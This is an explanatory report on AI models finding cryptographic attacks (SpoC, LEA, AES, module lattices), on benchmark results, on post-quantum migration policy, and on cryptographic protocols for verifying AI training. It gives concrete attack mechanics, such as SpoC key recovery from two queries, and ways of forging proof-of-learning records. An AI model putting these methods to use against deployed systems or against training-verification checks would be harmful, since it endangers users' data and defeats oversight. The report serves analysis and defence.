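The model's first runs ended with messages that AES was too well studied for any easy attacks to remain. An Anthropic researcher replied with a few short prompts asking for new attacks worth publishing. Three days after the last change of target, the model produced the main idea, and it refined the attack over the next few days. The search took about a week. Two researchers, neither a cryptographer, then took nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

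Mythos Preview improved attacks on less famous ciphers by more. LEA, an internationally standardized cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best attack on 13 of them had needed 2^98 pairs of messages. The model found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. For Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs, its improvement was less than tenfold. One would expect this pattern if the amount of earlier human effort matters most, but these few examples are not enough to establish it.

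### CryptanalysisBench

These were Anthropic's best results, and they are weak evidence of how often the models fail. CryptanalysisBench is broader, with 191 tasks, each built around one scheme. A practical break was already known for 49 of the schemes. For the other 142, the researchers either found none or knew only attacks too slow for the test. Three of the eight researchers work at Anthropic.

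The model gets the scheme's source code and documentation, and works on a separate computer from the one that holds the secrets. Its attack program then has to win one of the standard security games against new keys. If the game is a choice between two options, the program has to win at least 17 of 20 attempts, which random guessing would achieve in about one in 800 tests. Each model gets two tries at a task.

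| Model | Known breaks achieved, of 49 | Other schemes broken in at least one version, of 142 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 42 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 37 | 31 |
| Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 37 | 29 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 36 | 37 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 32 | 24 |

The last column includes versions that the researchers deliberately weakened, so it overstates the models' success against the original schemes. The five models together broke 14 of the 142 schemes at full strength. Ten of these breaks exploited mistakes in the supplied code, two used gaps in the specifications of LIMA and DAGS, and the other two exploited design flaws in KINDI and SpoC.

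SpoC was a candidate in NIST's lightweight competition. Human cryptanalysts had published attacks only on shortened versions or on a smaller variant, and some of those attacks needed large amounts of data. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 separately found that two encryption requests reveal the full 128-bit key, a flaw that had been in the public design for about seven years. If the message and the accompanying data are both empty, SpoC skips a scrambling step at the start. An attacker who compares that output with the output for a one-block message learns the cipher's whole internal state and can run the scrambling backwards to recover the key.

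When the models failed, they had often identified the right attack but could not turn it into a working program in time. None of them broke SIKE, although Castryck and Decru's attack had been public for four years. Many attempts failed because the model handed the whole problem to a general-purpose solver that never finished.

A model may also succeed by remembering a published attack. Fluri and colleagues tested for this with AIMer, because the efficient attack on its core function was published in May 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the tested models. The task gets harder as the attacker sees fewer public starting values used with the same secret. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 recovered the secret when the number of values was unlimited. With 150 or 25 values, Mythos 5 and an older model, Opus 4.7, recovered it using a trick that needs about 24. No model succeeded with 15, and none rediscovered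 the published attack's main method.

The models can therefore do cryptanalysis that they have not memorized, though they could not match the best human attack. Their results were also erratic. Mythos 5 failed with unlimited starting values, which should have been the easiest case. In a separate test, giving a model the published paper sometimes made it do worse. On one scheme, it followed the paper's demanding method for recovering the key and missed a much easier forgery that it had found without the paper.

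### A quantum algorithm for module lattices

Kyber and Dilithium, which NIST standardized as ML-KEM and ML-DSA, do not rely on HAWK's assumption, so the failure of that assumption did not affect them. Anthropic's next result was more closely related to these two schemes. On 30 November 2026 it published a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, the kind of structured lattice that both schemes use.

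A module lattice consists of k linked blocks, each with the symmetry of a system of polynomials of degree n. Ignoring smaller factors, the algorithm takes

n^(poly(k) · log n)

operations, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed number of blocks, this grows far more slowly with n than exponential time does. It also grows far more slowly than the slightly subexponential time of the recent classical attacks that use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

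The formula describes very large n, while both standards use n = 256. If the exponent were simply log₂ n, the attack would take only 256^8 = 2^64 operations, but the actual exponent is much larger. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), some of whose members had received the results two weeks early, used AI models to help estimate the number of operations. It found that even on assumptions that favor the attacker, breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. NIST's target for the smallest version of ML-KEM is 2^143 ordinary gates, so the older attacks remain much better.

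The larger versions of the standards also gain strength by adding blocks, while n stays the same. The new algorithm's advantage appears as n grows, and it needs more computation as k rises, so it does not undermine the larger versions in the way the formula first suggests. CIRG recommended continuing to adopt the standards and choosing the highest security level each application can support. It also encouraged combining schemes based on different mathematics.

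Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, gave similar reassurance and advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change of keys or algorithms was more likely to expose their data than the new attack. But neither Ryan nor CIRG considered the question settled. CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon, and nobody yet knows whether these will reduce the work the attack requires at n = 256.

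Anthropic also reported finding no better classical attack on mainstream lattice schemes, and no better quantum attack on those without extra structure. CIRG called this "meaningful evidence" for the unstructured schemes. Such evidence is unusual because cryptanalysts rarely publish their failures. Its weight depends on how thoroughly the models searched for attacks, and CIRG asked AI companies to disclose what they had attempted, which systems withstood attack and how much effort went into each. With that information, outsiders could begin to measure the scrutiny a scheme has received instead of inferring it from the scheme's age.

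### The joint statement of 5 December

Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their disclosure was much less open, and they did not name the algorithms. According to the statement, the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice results, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government before making the announcement, and are moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

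The remedy is to adopt post-quantum cryptography, so the affected algorithms are probably among the older public-key systems it replaces. Outsiders can infer little more because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, whereas anyone could read and run the attacks on SIKE and HAWK.

There is a good argument for keeping attacks on algorithms in use secret. Publishing the attack on HAWK endangered nobody because HAWK was only a candidate, but replacing an algorithm used across the internet takes years. A published attack would help attackers immediately and most defenders only later. Even a theoretical attack could help someone find a practical one. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports withholding discoveries that threaten systems in use while their owners prepare. Goldwasser, who won the Turing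 Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, also warns against slowing the research, since rivals can make the same discoveries.

That warning is also a reason not to keep the weaknesses secret for long. If two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, a third may find them soon. Users who do not know which algorithm is weak cannot decide what to replace first, and nobody outside can check whether the companies have judged the danger correctly. The US government also knows of weaknesses that other governments cannot identify, much as the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s when outsiders did not. A foreign state has little reason to accept the companies' assurance that the threat is not immediate.

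Both companies are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from developing attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards protect users from criminals but may also block honest reviewers. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because such safeguards blocked the work. Saarinen compares the restrictions to US attempts in the 1990s to control the spread of cryptography, and wants powerful open models for mathematics.

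Withholding the methods for a limited time seems justified, but the companies set no date for publishing them. They could at least publish a hash of each full report now, as Anthropic did for the software flaws it found in April. Outsiders could later use the hashes to confirm what the companies knew in December, and a fixed release date would assure them that the review was only delayed.

### Claims that failed, and the slower step

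Several other claims from 2026 failed when checked. On 17 May, Ming-Xing Luo of Southwest Jiaotong University posted a quantum attack that supposedly broke ML-KEM, Falcon, HAWK and other lattice schemes with about 1,400 error-corrected qubits. Ivezic (2026), in *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU*, listed the errors he had found with the cryptographer Jasmine Sandler. The worst was that the attack computed the same object for any two keys that shared a public matrix, even if their secrets differed, so the result could not reveal either secret. One set of registers would also need nearly 3 million qubits according to the algorithm's own formulas. Luo had not tested the attack even on a toy example. Two other specialists had confirmed fatal flaws by 25 May.

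In June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues described a way to recover HAWK keys in polynomial time in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*. This would have been far worse for the scheme than Anthropic's attack. The method relied on four unproved assumptions, and they did not claim to have broken HAWK. It repeats a random trial until it succeeds, so it is fast only if the chance of success falls slowly as n grows.

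Saarinen spent two days implementing the method with AI models, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. At n = 8, 17 of 2,467 trials succeeded, and at n = 16 none of 51 did. Fifty-one trials are too few to settle much, but success requires an object to fall into one particular class, and the typical number of classes rose from 242 at n = 8 to about 87,000 at n = 16. At n = 512 the method would have almost no chance of succeeding. Saarinen published these results ten days after the original paper, and Ling, one of Nelson's co-authors, accepted that the assumption was wrong. A quantum algorithm that Simon published in August also failed after other researchers examined it.

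AI therefore speeds up checking attacks as well as finding them, but how long checking takes relative to finding depends on whether the attack can be run. Reviewers can confirm within hours that a program recovers HAWK-256 keys, and a false claim often fails on the first small example. Nobody can run the AES attack, and checking it took about four times as long as finding it. The checkers' inexperience caused some of that delay, but specialists are scarce, and a model can produce long technical arguments much faster than they can read them. Checking is now the slower step for theoretical attacks. Reviewers can shorten it by asking for a machine-checked proof, or for an attack that breaks a reduced version of the scheme, before they spend a month on the full argument.

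## Combining schemes and preparing to replace them

Reviewers may need months to settle whether a theoretical attack works, and users have to encrypt their data in the meantime. Users can combine two schemes in a hybrid, so that an attacker has to break both. They can also build systems with cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly and safely.

### How a hybrid key exchange works

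The most widely used hybrid, X25519MLKEM768, pairs ML-KEM with X25519, an elliptic-curve key exchange that Bernstein published in 2006. It works inside Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web connections. Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron, in *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3*, set out the general method:

1. The browser generates a fresh key pair for each scheme and sends both public keys, joined end to end.
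2. The server uses the ML-KEM public key to create a secret s₁ and a ciphertext that contains it. It also generates its own X25519 key pair and combines its private key with the browser's public key to get a second secret, s₂.
3. The server sends back the ciphertext and its X25519 public key. The browser decrypts the first to get s₁ and combines the second with its own private key to get s₂.
4. Both sides join the two secrets and feed them, along with a hash of the messages exchanged, into a key-derivation function (KDF), which turns them into encryption keys:

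key = KDF(s₁ ‖ s₂, messages)

An attacker who has broken X25519 learns s₂ but still lacks the 32 bytes of s₁, and without them the key looks random. The same is true if only the other scheme is broken. Both cases depend on the KDF, which is built from a hash function, so a hybrid still relies on one shared component. Including the messages ensures that any change to them produces a different key. Otherwise, someone who had broken one scheme might be able to replace its ciphertext with another that contains the same secret.

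The table gives the bytes each side sends. The ML-KEM sizes come from Connolly (2026), in *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*.

| Key exchange | Browser sends | Server sends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 alone | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| ML-KEM-768 alone | 1,184 | 1,088 | 2,272 |
| X25519MLKEM768 | 1,216 | 1,120 | 2,336 |
| SecP384r1MLKEM1024 | 1,665 | 1,665 | 3,330 |

Nearly all the extra size comes from ML-KEM, so keeping X25519 as a backup adds only 64 bytes. Each scheme takes well under a millisecond on a modern processor. When Google turned on an early version of this hybrid in desktop Chrome, the median time to set up a connection rose by about 4 percent. The larger messages caused more trouble than the computation, because the browser's opening message no longer fit in one network packet and some older equipment could not handle that.

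### The SIKE experiment

In 2019, Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, tested two hybrids on real connections. One combined X25519 with a lattice scheme from the NTRU family, and the other combined X25519 with SIKE. SIKE's public key was smaller, at 330 bytes compared with 1,138 for the lattice scheme, but each SIKE operation took several milliseconds. The lattice hybrid was faster on most connections.

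Three years later, the attack on SIKE broke half of the second hybrid. The test had used SIKE's smallest parameters, which an attacker could break in 22 seconds by October 2022. Each connection had its own keys, so someone with recordings would have had to repeat the attack for each one, which was practical at that speed. They would then have had s₁ but would still have had to break X25519, so the traffic was as safe as ordinary web traffic of the time. If the companies had used SIKE alone, anyone with the recordings and a laptop could have read the traffic.

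### How much a second scheme helps

Suppose each of two schemes has a 5 percent chance of failing while the data still matters. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, a twentieth of the risk of using one scheme.

A shared cause can remove most of that benefit. Let c be the chance of an event that breaks both schemes at once, and r the chance that a scheme fails for its own reasons if no such event occurs. The chance that both fail is then

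c + (1 − c)r².

If c is 1 percent and each scheme's total risk is still 5 percent, r is about 4 percent and the chance of losing both schemes is 1.2 percent, nearly five times what it would be if the risks were independent. If half of each scheme's risk is shared, the chance is 2.6 percent. If all of it is shared, the second scheme adds no protection.

Two schemes based on structured lattices share a lot of risk, so CIRG recommended combining schemes that use different kinds of mathematics. Pairing X25519 with ML-KEM does that, but a large quantum computer would break X25519 and leave only ML-KEM. Failures in different fields are also no longer fully independent, because the same AI models now search all those fields for weaknesses. Two schemes in the same software library can also fail together, even if their mathematics is unrelated.

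### The dispute over hybrids

The NSA long discouraged hybrids in US national security systems. It had confidence in ML-KEM alone, and argued that a hybrid adds complexity and requires a second migration later to remove the older scheme. In a March conference talk, Stern (2026) listed ML-KEM-1024 as the NSA's approved method for agreeing on keys and expected no major changes to the list.

Germany's BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, took the opposite position in their guidance and called for pairing the new schemes with established ones, because the new ones had a shorter record of surviving attack. They made an exception for hash-based signatures, which depend only on well-studied hash functions. ANSSI planned to make the pairing optional from about 2030.

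The same argument has divided the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the TLS specifications. Its members agreed to publish hybrids, and a standard called RFC 10024 appeared in August 2026 with three combinations. According to the IESG, the IETF's steering group, the members disagreed over which combinations to mark as recommended. They argued more fiercely over Connolly's specification for using ML-KEM on its own.

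That draft went through three last calls for objections in its working group and several appeals, as *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026) recounts. The IETF decides by "rough consensus", which the group's chairs judge without a formal vote, but opponents still counted the responses. Andrew, in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, puts the second call at 22 to 21 against publication and complains that one supporter was an NSA employee who had never posted to the list before. Andrew was recruiting objectors, so the count should be treated with some caution.

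Bernstein, the most persistent opponent, wrote on his blog, cr.yp.to (2026), that dissenters had to keep spelling out their objections while supporters could just reply "+1". He also pointed to the NSA's interest in mass surveillance. He has a stake in the debate because he designed X25519, but others without that stake reached the same view. Sardar (2026), in *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange and Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*, preferred hybrids until a quantum computer can completely break the older half.

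By October 2026 the steering group had approved Connolly's draft, which was still waiting for an editor in early November. The IETF will publish it for information only, with an "N" in the column for recommended methods, which means the IETF takes no position on whether the method is suitable. Buyers required to use ML-KEM alone can then cite the document, and everyone else can keep using hybrids.

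The NSA then softened its position in an advisory of 2 December, which tells operators who need a hybrid to follow RFC 10024. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains cryptographic software, reads this as a reversal of all the agency's earlier advice, made because X25519MLKEM768 is already widely available. Valsorda also thinks the change makes the NSA's stated motive of simplicity more believable.

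On the technical question, BSI and ANSSI have the better case for now. A hybrid adds only 64 bytes and protects against a mistake in ML-KEM's mathematics or code. The KyberSlash timing leaks, for example, would have exposed only the Kyber half of a hybrid. The NSA's objection is stronger for specialised hardware, where every extra algorithm needs its own circuit, testing and certification.

Hybrids also made it safer to adopt ML-KEM early. Many cautious users kept X25519 in case the newer scheme failed, but X25519 now looks more likely to fail, and ML-KEM would then protect them.

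### Agility and its costs

TLS can already switch algorithms. The browser lists the methods it supports, and the server picks one. If the server does not support any hybrid method, the two can fall back to an older one. This fallback keeps old and new systems compatible, but an attacker can exploit it.

In a downgrade attack, someone who controls the network alters the opening messages so that both sides choose a weak method they would normally avoid. The Logjam attack of 2015 made connections use 512-bit keys, which were left over from American export rules of the 1990s. After about a week of preparation for a commonly used set of parameters, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. About 8 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable, although almost no one still needed such weak keys.

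TLS 1.3, the current version, makes downgrades harder because each side checks a record of the whole exchange, which the server signs. But an attacker who can forge the server's signature can also forge that record. Valsorda points out that authentication is secure only when a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key. Adding a strong signature method does little if the software still accepts a certificate that relies on a weak one. A hybrid signature avoids this problem by requiring both signatures to be valid. A state checking claims about AI training could similarly require two proofs.

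Offering more choices also requires more code. The wolfSSL forgery exploited a mix-up between two signature methods, and the intruders at Juniper only had to replace a constant. A system with a few complete, tested combinations and a reliable way to disable old ones is safer than one that lets users mix algorithms freely.

Past migrations have been slow:

- **DES:** AES became a standard in 2001, but NIST allowed Triple DES, which applies the old cipher three times, for new encryption until the end of 2023.
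- **SHA-1:** Browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates 12 years after the first attack on the full function. NIST plans to retire it completely by the end of 2030, another 13 years later.
- **RSA:** According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the NSA urged users in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later it told those who had not yet moved to save their money for post-quantum schemes.

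NIST has said that full adoption of a new standard can take 20 years. John concludes in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* that the post-quantum competition was too long and that NIST should have picked the most promising candidates much earlier. But a shorter contest would have left less time to find flaws, and Rainbow was among NIST's most promising candidates for years before it was broken. Hybrids ease this conflict between speed and scrutiny because users can deploy a good candidate while others are still attacking it, as Google and Cloudflare did.

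### The advice of November and December 2026

On 30 November, CIRG also advised designing systems so that their owners can replace individual schemes quickly. Two days later, the NSA called on operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to quantum-resistant encryption. It told them to list the algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. New purchases for these systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

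The methods the advisory told operators to look for included all elliptic curves except P-384 and P-521, but it still accepted RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a temporary measure. The advisory did not name a broken algorithm, but Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and the one X25519 uses, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA.

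Google's decision the next day fits Valsorda's reading better. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome will stop trusting certificates issued by authorities that use P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. It did not explain why it had singled out P-256. About one in four current web certificates depends on such an authority, according to Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026), but nearly all of them will expire before the deadline anyway. Website owners have 102 days to make the change, and most will do so through an ordinary renewal. Military equipment that has to run for decades is not routinely renewed in this way.

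Other deadlines vary with the owner's resources and the system's importance:

| Who | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems, with critical ones earlier | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US government, most important systems | Key exchange | End of 2030 |
| US government, most important systems | Signatures | End of 2031 |

The government dates come from an executive order described in Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). The previous federal deadline was 2035.

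Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, also urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted faster action on sensitive and critical systems but a "measured approach" for most users. Ryan's advice to wait was for people who already use the new standards, so it does not conflict with the NSA's call for speed.

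For most organisations, it makes sense to move key exchange to a hybrid scheme before replacing signatures. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later, but cannot use a forged signature to impersonate a server in a connection that has already ended.

### What a hybrid cannot repair

Replacing an algorithm does not protect traffic that an opponent has already recorded. The 2019 connections that combined SIKE with X25519 have depended on X25519 alone since SIKE was broken in 2022. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, an opponent who recorded those connections may eventually read them, and neither Google nor Cloudflare can prevent that. A hybrid protects a secret only until both of its schemes are broken. SMBlog notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, and public-key cryptography is only about 50 years old.

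A hybrid also fails if an error exposes both secrets. A memory flaw may let an attacker read s₁ and s₂ directly, or the encryption key itself. A bad random number generator is just as serious, because both schemes usually draw on the same one. ML-KEM makes this problem slightly worse. The sender starts with 32 random bytes, and Connolly warns that anyone with the private key can recover them exactly. Kyber originally hashed these bytes first to hide the generator's raw output, but NIST removed that step from the final standard, reasoning that users must have an approved generator anyway. Dual_EC_DRBG was once an approved generator, and Shumow and Ferguson needed 32 bytes of its output to predict the rest.

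## Cryptographic protocols for verifying AI training and the scrutiny they have had

Encryption and signatures mostly protect honest parties from outsiders. A treaty on AI training would need protection against its own members. The state making a claim about its training (the prover) may have a reason to lie, and the state checking the claim (the verifier) may want to steal secrets. A protocol between them needs soundness, meaning that a prover has only a negligible probability of getting a false claim accepted. Ideally, it is also zero-knowledge, so the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

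### What a state might want proved

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists properties of a training run that a rule could cover, including the total computation used, the contents of the training data (such as code for exploiting software flaws), settings such as the share of reinforcement learning, and the finished model's test scores. The prover also has to show that the declared run produced the model in question. Otherwise, it could present the records of a harmless run alongside a different model.

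Negative claims are harder to verify, because no record of a declared run can show that a secret one did not happen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore proposes accounting for all large-scale use of AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the same reasoning to one site: if verified claims cover nearly everything a data center did, it had little capacity left for a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes only checking that chips are not doing large training runs at all, because nobody can yet define dangerous development well enough to ban it directly. All of this depends on knowing where the chips are, which cryptography cannot establish. Shavit would track them through the supply chain, and wants the whole system to work even against government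 hackers.

### Training records and spot checks

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the first method in March 2021, to settle disputes over stolen models and to check the work of hired computers. The developer saves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, every k steps. It also records the settings and which data it used, with a hash of the data. The verifier picks some intervals, starts from the saved weights, repeats the k steps and compares its result W′ with the saved weights W:

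d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

Here d measures the distance between the two sets of weights. The tolerance δ is needed because running the same steps on two machines gives slightly different results.

If a fraction f of the intervals is false and the verifier reruns m of them at random, it misses every false one with probability (1 − f)^m. If 1 percent of 10,000 intervals are false, 300 reruns catch at least one about 95 percent of the time and use 3 percent of the original training compute. If only one interval is false, the verifier misses it 97 percent of the time. These figures assume that rerunning a false interval exposes it.

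Jia and colleagues had argued that faking a record would take at least as much work as training. Five months later, in August 2021, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) produced false records that passed the scheme's check with much less work. Their paper, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, also pointed out that nobody had proved the claim. The following May, three of the scheme's designers and a fourth researcher replied in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which described the scheme as "non-cryptographic".

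In August 2022, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* presented attacks that needed less computation and less knowledge of the original training than earlier ones. It also concluded that checking the scheme's assumptions would require solving "fundamental open questions in deep learning theory". RSA's designers could point to factoring, a precise problem that mathematicians had studied for centuries, but nobody could yet state proof-of-learning's claim about training precisely enough to test it in the same way.

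Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal, which they called proof-of-training-data. The prover must show which data produced the model, and the check must withstand any feasible amount of computation, even more than honest training takes. They made two main repairs. The developer commits before training to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, which removes choices that a cheat could exploit. The verifier also tests whether the model remembers the data it supposedly just saw:

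M = average loss on unseen data − loss on the training example

Loss measures how badly a model predicts an example. Models briefly fit recent examples unusually well and then partly forget them, so M should jump at the first save after the model trains on an example. The verifier can look for this jump by testing a small sample of data at every save, without repeating any training. Choi and colleagues saw the effect in GPT-2 and in models with up to a billion parameters. Their combined checks caught the attacks known at the time and added as little as 1.3 percent to the cost of training.

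They called the methods "not provably robust". Their definition requires only that the chance of accepting a false record be well below one half, whereas cryptographers usually want a chance of about 1 in 2^128. A modest chance of detection may still deter a state that fears exposure. But the checks would almost certainly miss a change to a few data points, so they are better suited to enforcing a limit on computation than a ban on training with a small set of dangerous texts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the designers had tested single attacks but not combinations of them.

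The verifier in this scheme sees the data and the weights, and Choi and colleagues left the problem of keeping them secret to later work. Shavit's earlier design hashes the records and has both sides jointly and securely rerun parts of the training, but he presented it as a set of open problems.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could solve the secrecy problem. The prover writes the computation as a very large system of equations, called a circuit, and proves, without revealing the values, that it knows values satisfying every equation. The difficulty is the computing time this takes. The table draws on *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) for logistic regression, a simple statistical model; *zkDL* (2023); and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which also gives the time for an earlier system called Kaizen.

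| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression, 1,024 inputs | One pass over 262,144 examples | 72 seconds, including training |
| zkDL, 2023 | 8 layers, 10 million parameters | One training step | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen, 2024 | Simplified VGG-11 image model, 10 million parameters | One training step | About 15 minutes |
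| zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Score on a short text | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | Language model, 13 billion parameters | Score on a short text | 131 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 training steps would take nearly three years, even for a model thousands of times smaller than today's large ones. zkDL is much faster on a different kind of network, so parameter count alone is a poor predictor of proving time.

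Liang and colleagues reached larger models by not proving the training at all:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and an acceptable range.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts, too late for the developer to adjust the model to them.
4. The developer proves the committed model's score on those texts.

The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. The times cover the main operations of the model, measured separately on a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The proof does not show how much computation or which data went into the model. It could help enforce a rule about one declared model's performance, but could not rule out a better model that the state never committed to.

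Proving a full training run at this scale is still far off. Training on a trillion tokens means processing about two billion texts of that length. At 131 seconds each, proving this would take around 8,000 years on the same hardware, or eight years on a thousand such machines, not counting the weight updates.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training* instead proposes controlling hardware noise so that an auditor can repeat the training exactly. This takes less computation than a proof, but both sides have to trust the auditor. Choi and colleagues note that governments would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined to repeat every training run in full.

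### What the methods rest on

The protocols use some well-tested parts, but a competition has tested only a few of them.

| Part | Where it appears | Tested in a competition? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard hash functions | Commitments to records | SHA-3 yes; SHA-2 no, but public since 2001 |
| Poseidon and similar hash functions | Many zero-knowledge proofs | No, but paid attacks since 2021 |
| Fiat-Shamir transform | Proofs that need no live verifier | Only as part of signature schemes |
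| Circuits and proof software | All zero-knowledge proofs | No |
| Claims about how training behaves | Spot checks | No |

An attacker would therefore probably not try to break SHA-3. Passing the spot checks with a false training record does not require breaking any hash function, and neither does exploiting a missing equation in a circuit.

### The 2025 attack on Fiat-Shamir

Many proofs start as a conversation in which the prover commits to its values, the verifier picks a random challenge, and the prover answers. The Fiat-Shamir transform, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986 and MQDSS used for its signatures, replaces the verifier's choice with a hash:

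challenge = H(claim, commitment)

The prover can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later. In 1996, David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved a version of this secure, assuming the hash function behaves like a source of pure randomness, which no real hash function does. In the early 2000s, researchers built protocols that failed with every real hash function, but these were so artificial that most programmers ignored them.

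Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, extended the problem to a standard proof system that was in use. They showed that, for any hash function and any program, a prover can write another program that behaves identically but has an accepted proof of whatever output the prover chooses, even a false one. Examining what a program does is therefore not enough to establish that proofs about it are sound.

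The work grew out of a planned bounty for attacks on Fiat-Shamir. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, asked Ron Rothblum to review the draft rules in October 2024. He found that the foundation's cryptographers did not know about the earlier failures. The company Polyhedra quickly patched Expander, its version of the affected system. That repair and a later one by Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev require the checked program to be simpler than the hash function. Some applications cannot meet that condition, and it would be especially hard to meet for a training run because the computation is so large.

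Experts disagree about the danger. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the affected situations "highly contrived" and does not expect practical attacks. Ran Canetti told Quanta that it was "probably a pretty serious attack", because someone could hide a malicious change in complicated code. Canetti's concern matters more for arms control, since the state under inspection may have written the training program. Two states can avoid Fiat-Shamir by having the verifier supply random challenges during the proof, but then a third country could not check the result afterwards without trusting that the challenges were random.

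### Flaws in deployed proof systems

Justin Thaler, who works on proof systems, told Quanta he was more worried in the near term about programming mistakes in Fiat-Shamir than about the new attack. The record of reported flaws supports his concern. In *SoK*, Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) collected 141 flaws reported between 2018 and 2024 in systems using SNARKs, which are short proofs that a verifier can check quickly. Of these, 124 broke soundness, 14 made the system reject true claims or otherwise fail for honest users, and 3 leaked secrets.

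Most of the flaws (99) were in the circuits, and 95 of those came from missing equations. Suppose a circuit must check that a number X is not zero. The prover supplies another number H, and the circuit requires X·H = 1, which has no solution if X is zero. If the programmer computes H but forgets to include the equation, tests with honest provers still pass, but a dishonest prover can set X to zero. A circuit for training a language model would have far more places to make this mistake.

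The survey shows where auditors found flaws but does not measure how common flaws are. Many reports did not include a working attack, and nobody had publicly reported a criminal exploiting any of the flaws. Leaks may also be underrepresented, because a leak does not make a false proof pass and is therefore harder for a tester to notice.

Two years later, OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reported the same mistake in six proof systems, whose Fiat-Shamir challenges did not depend on everything they should have. This allowed proofs of impossible statements. One of the six was Expander, which Polyhedra had patched against the 2025 attack months earlier. All six teams have made the repairs, which took a line or two of code.

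OtterSec partly blames research papers for the mistake. Papers usually describe the interactive version of a protocol and prove it secure, then leave programmers to work out what to hash. Chaliasos and colleagues had already traced an earlier group of flaws to the same omission. Anyone who turns a paper on proving AI training into a working system will face the same gap.

### Paying people to attack Poseidon

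Proof systems often do arithmetic modulo a large prime, while SHA-256 works on individual bits, so proving one SHA-256 step can take tens of thousands of equations. Poseidon, a hash function published in 2019, needs only hundreds. It raises numbers to a small power, such as x³, and mixes them with a matrix. This makes proofs faster to produce, but it also gives attackers a simpler system of equations to solve.

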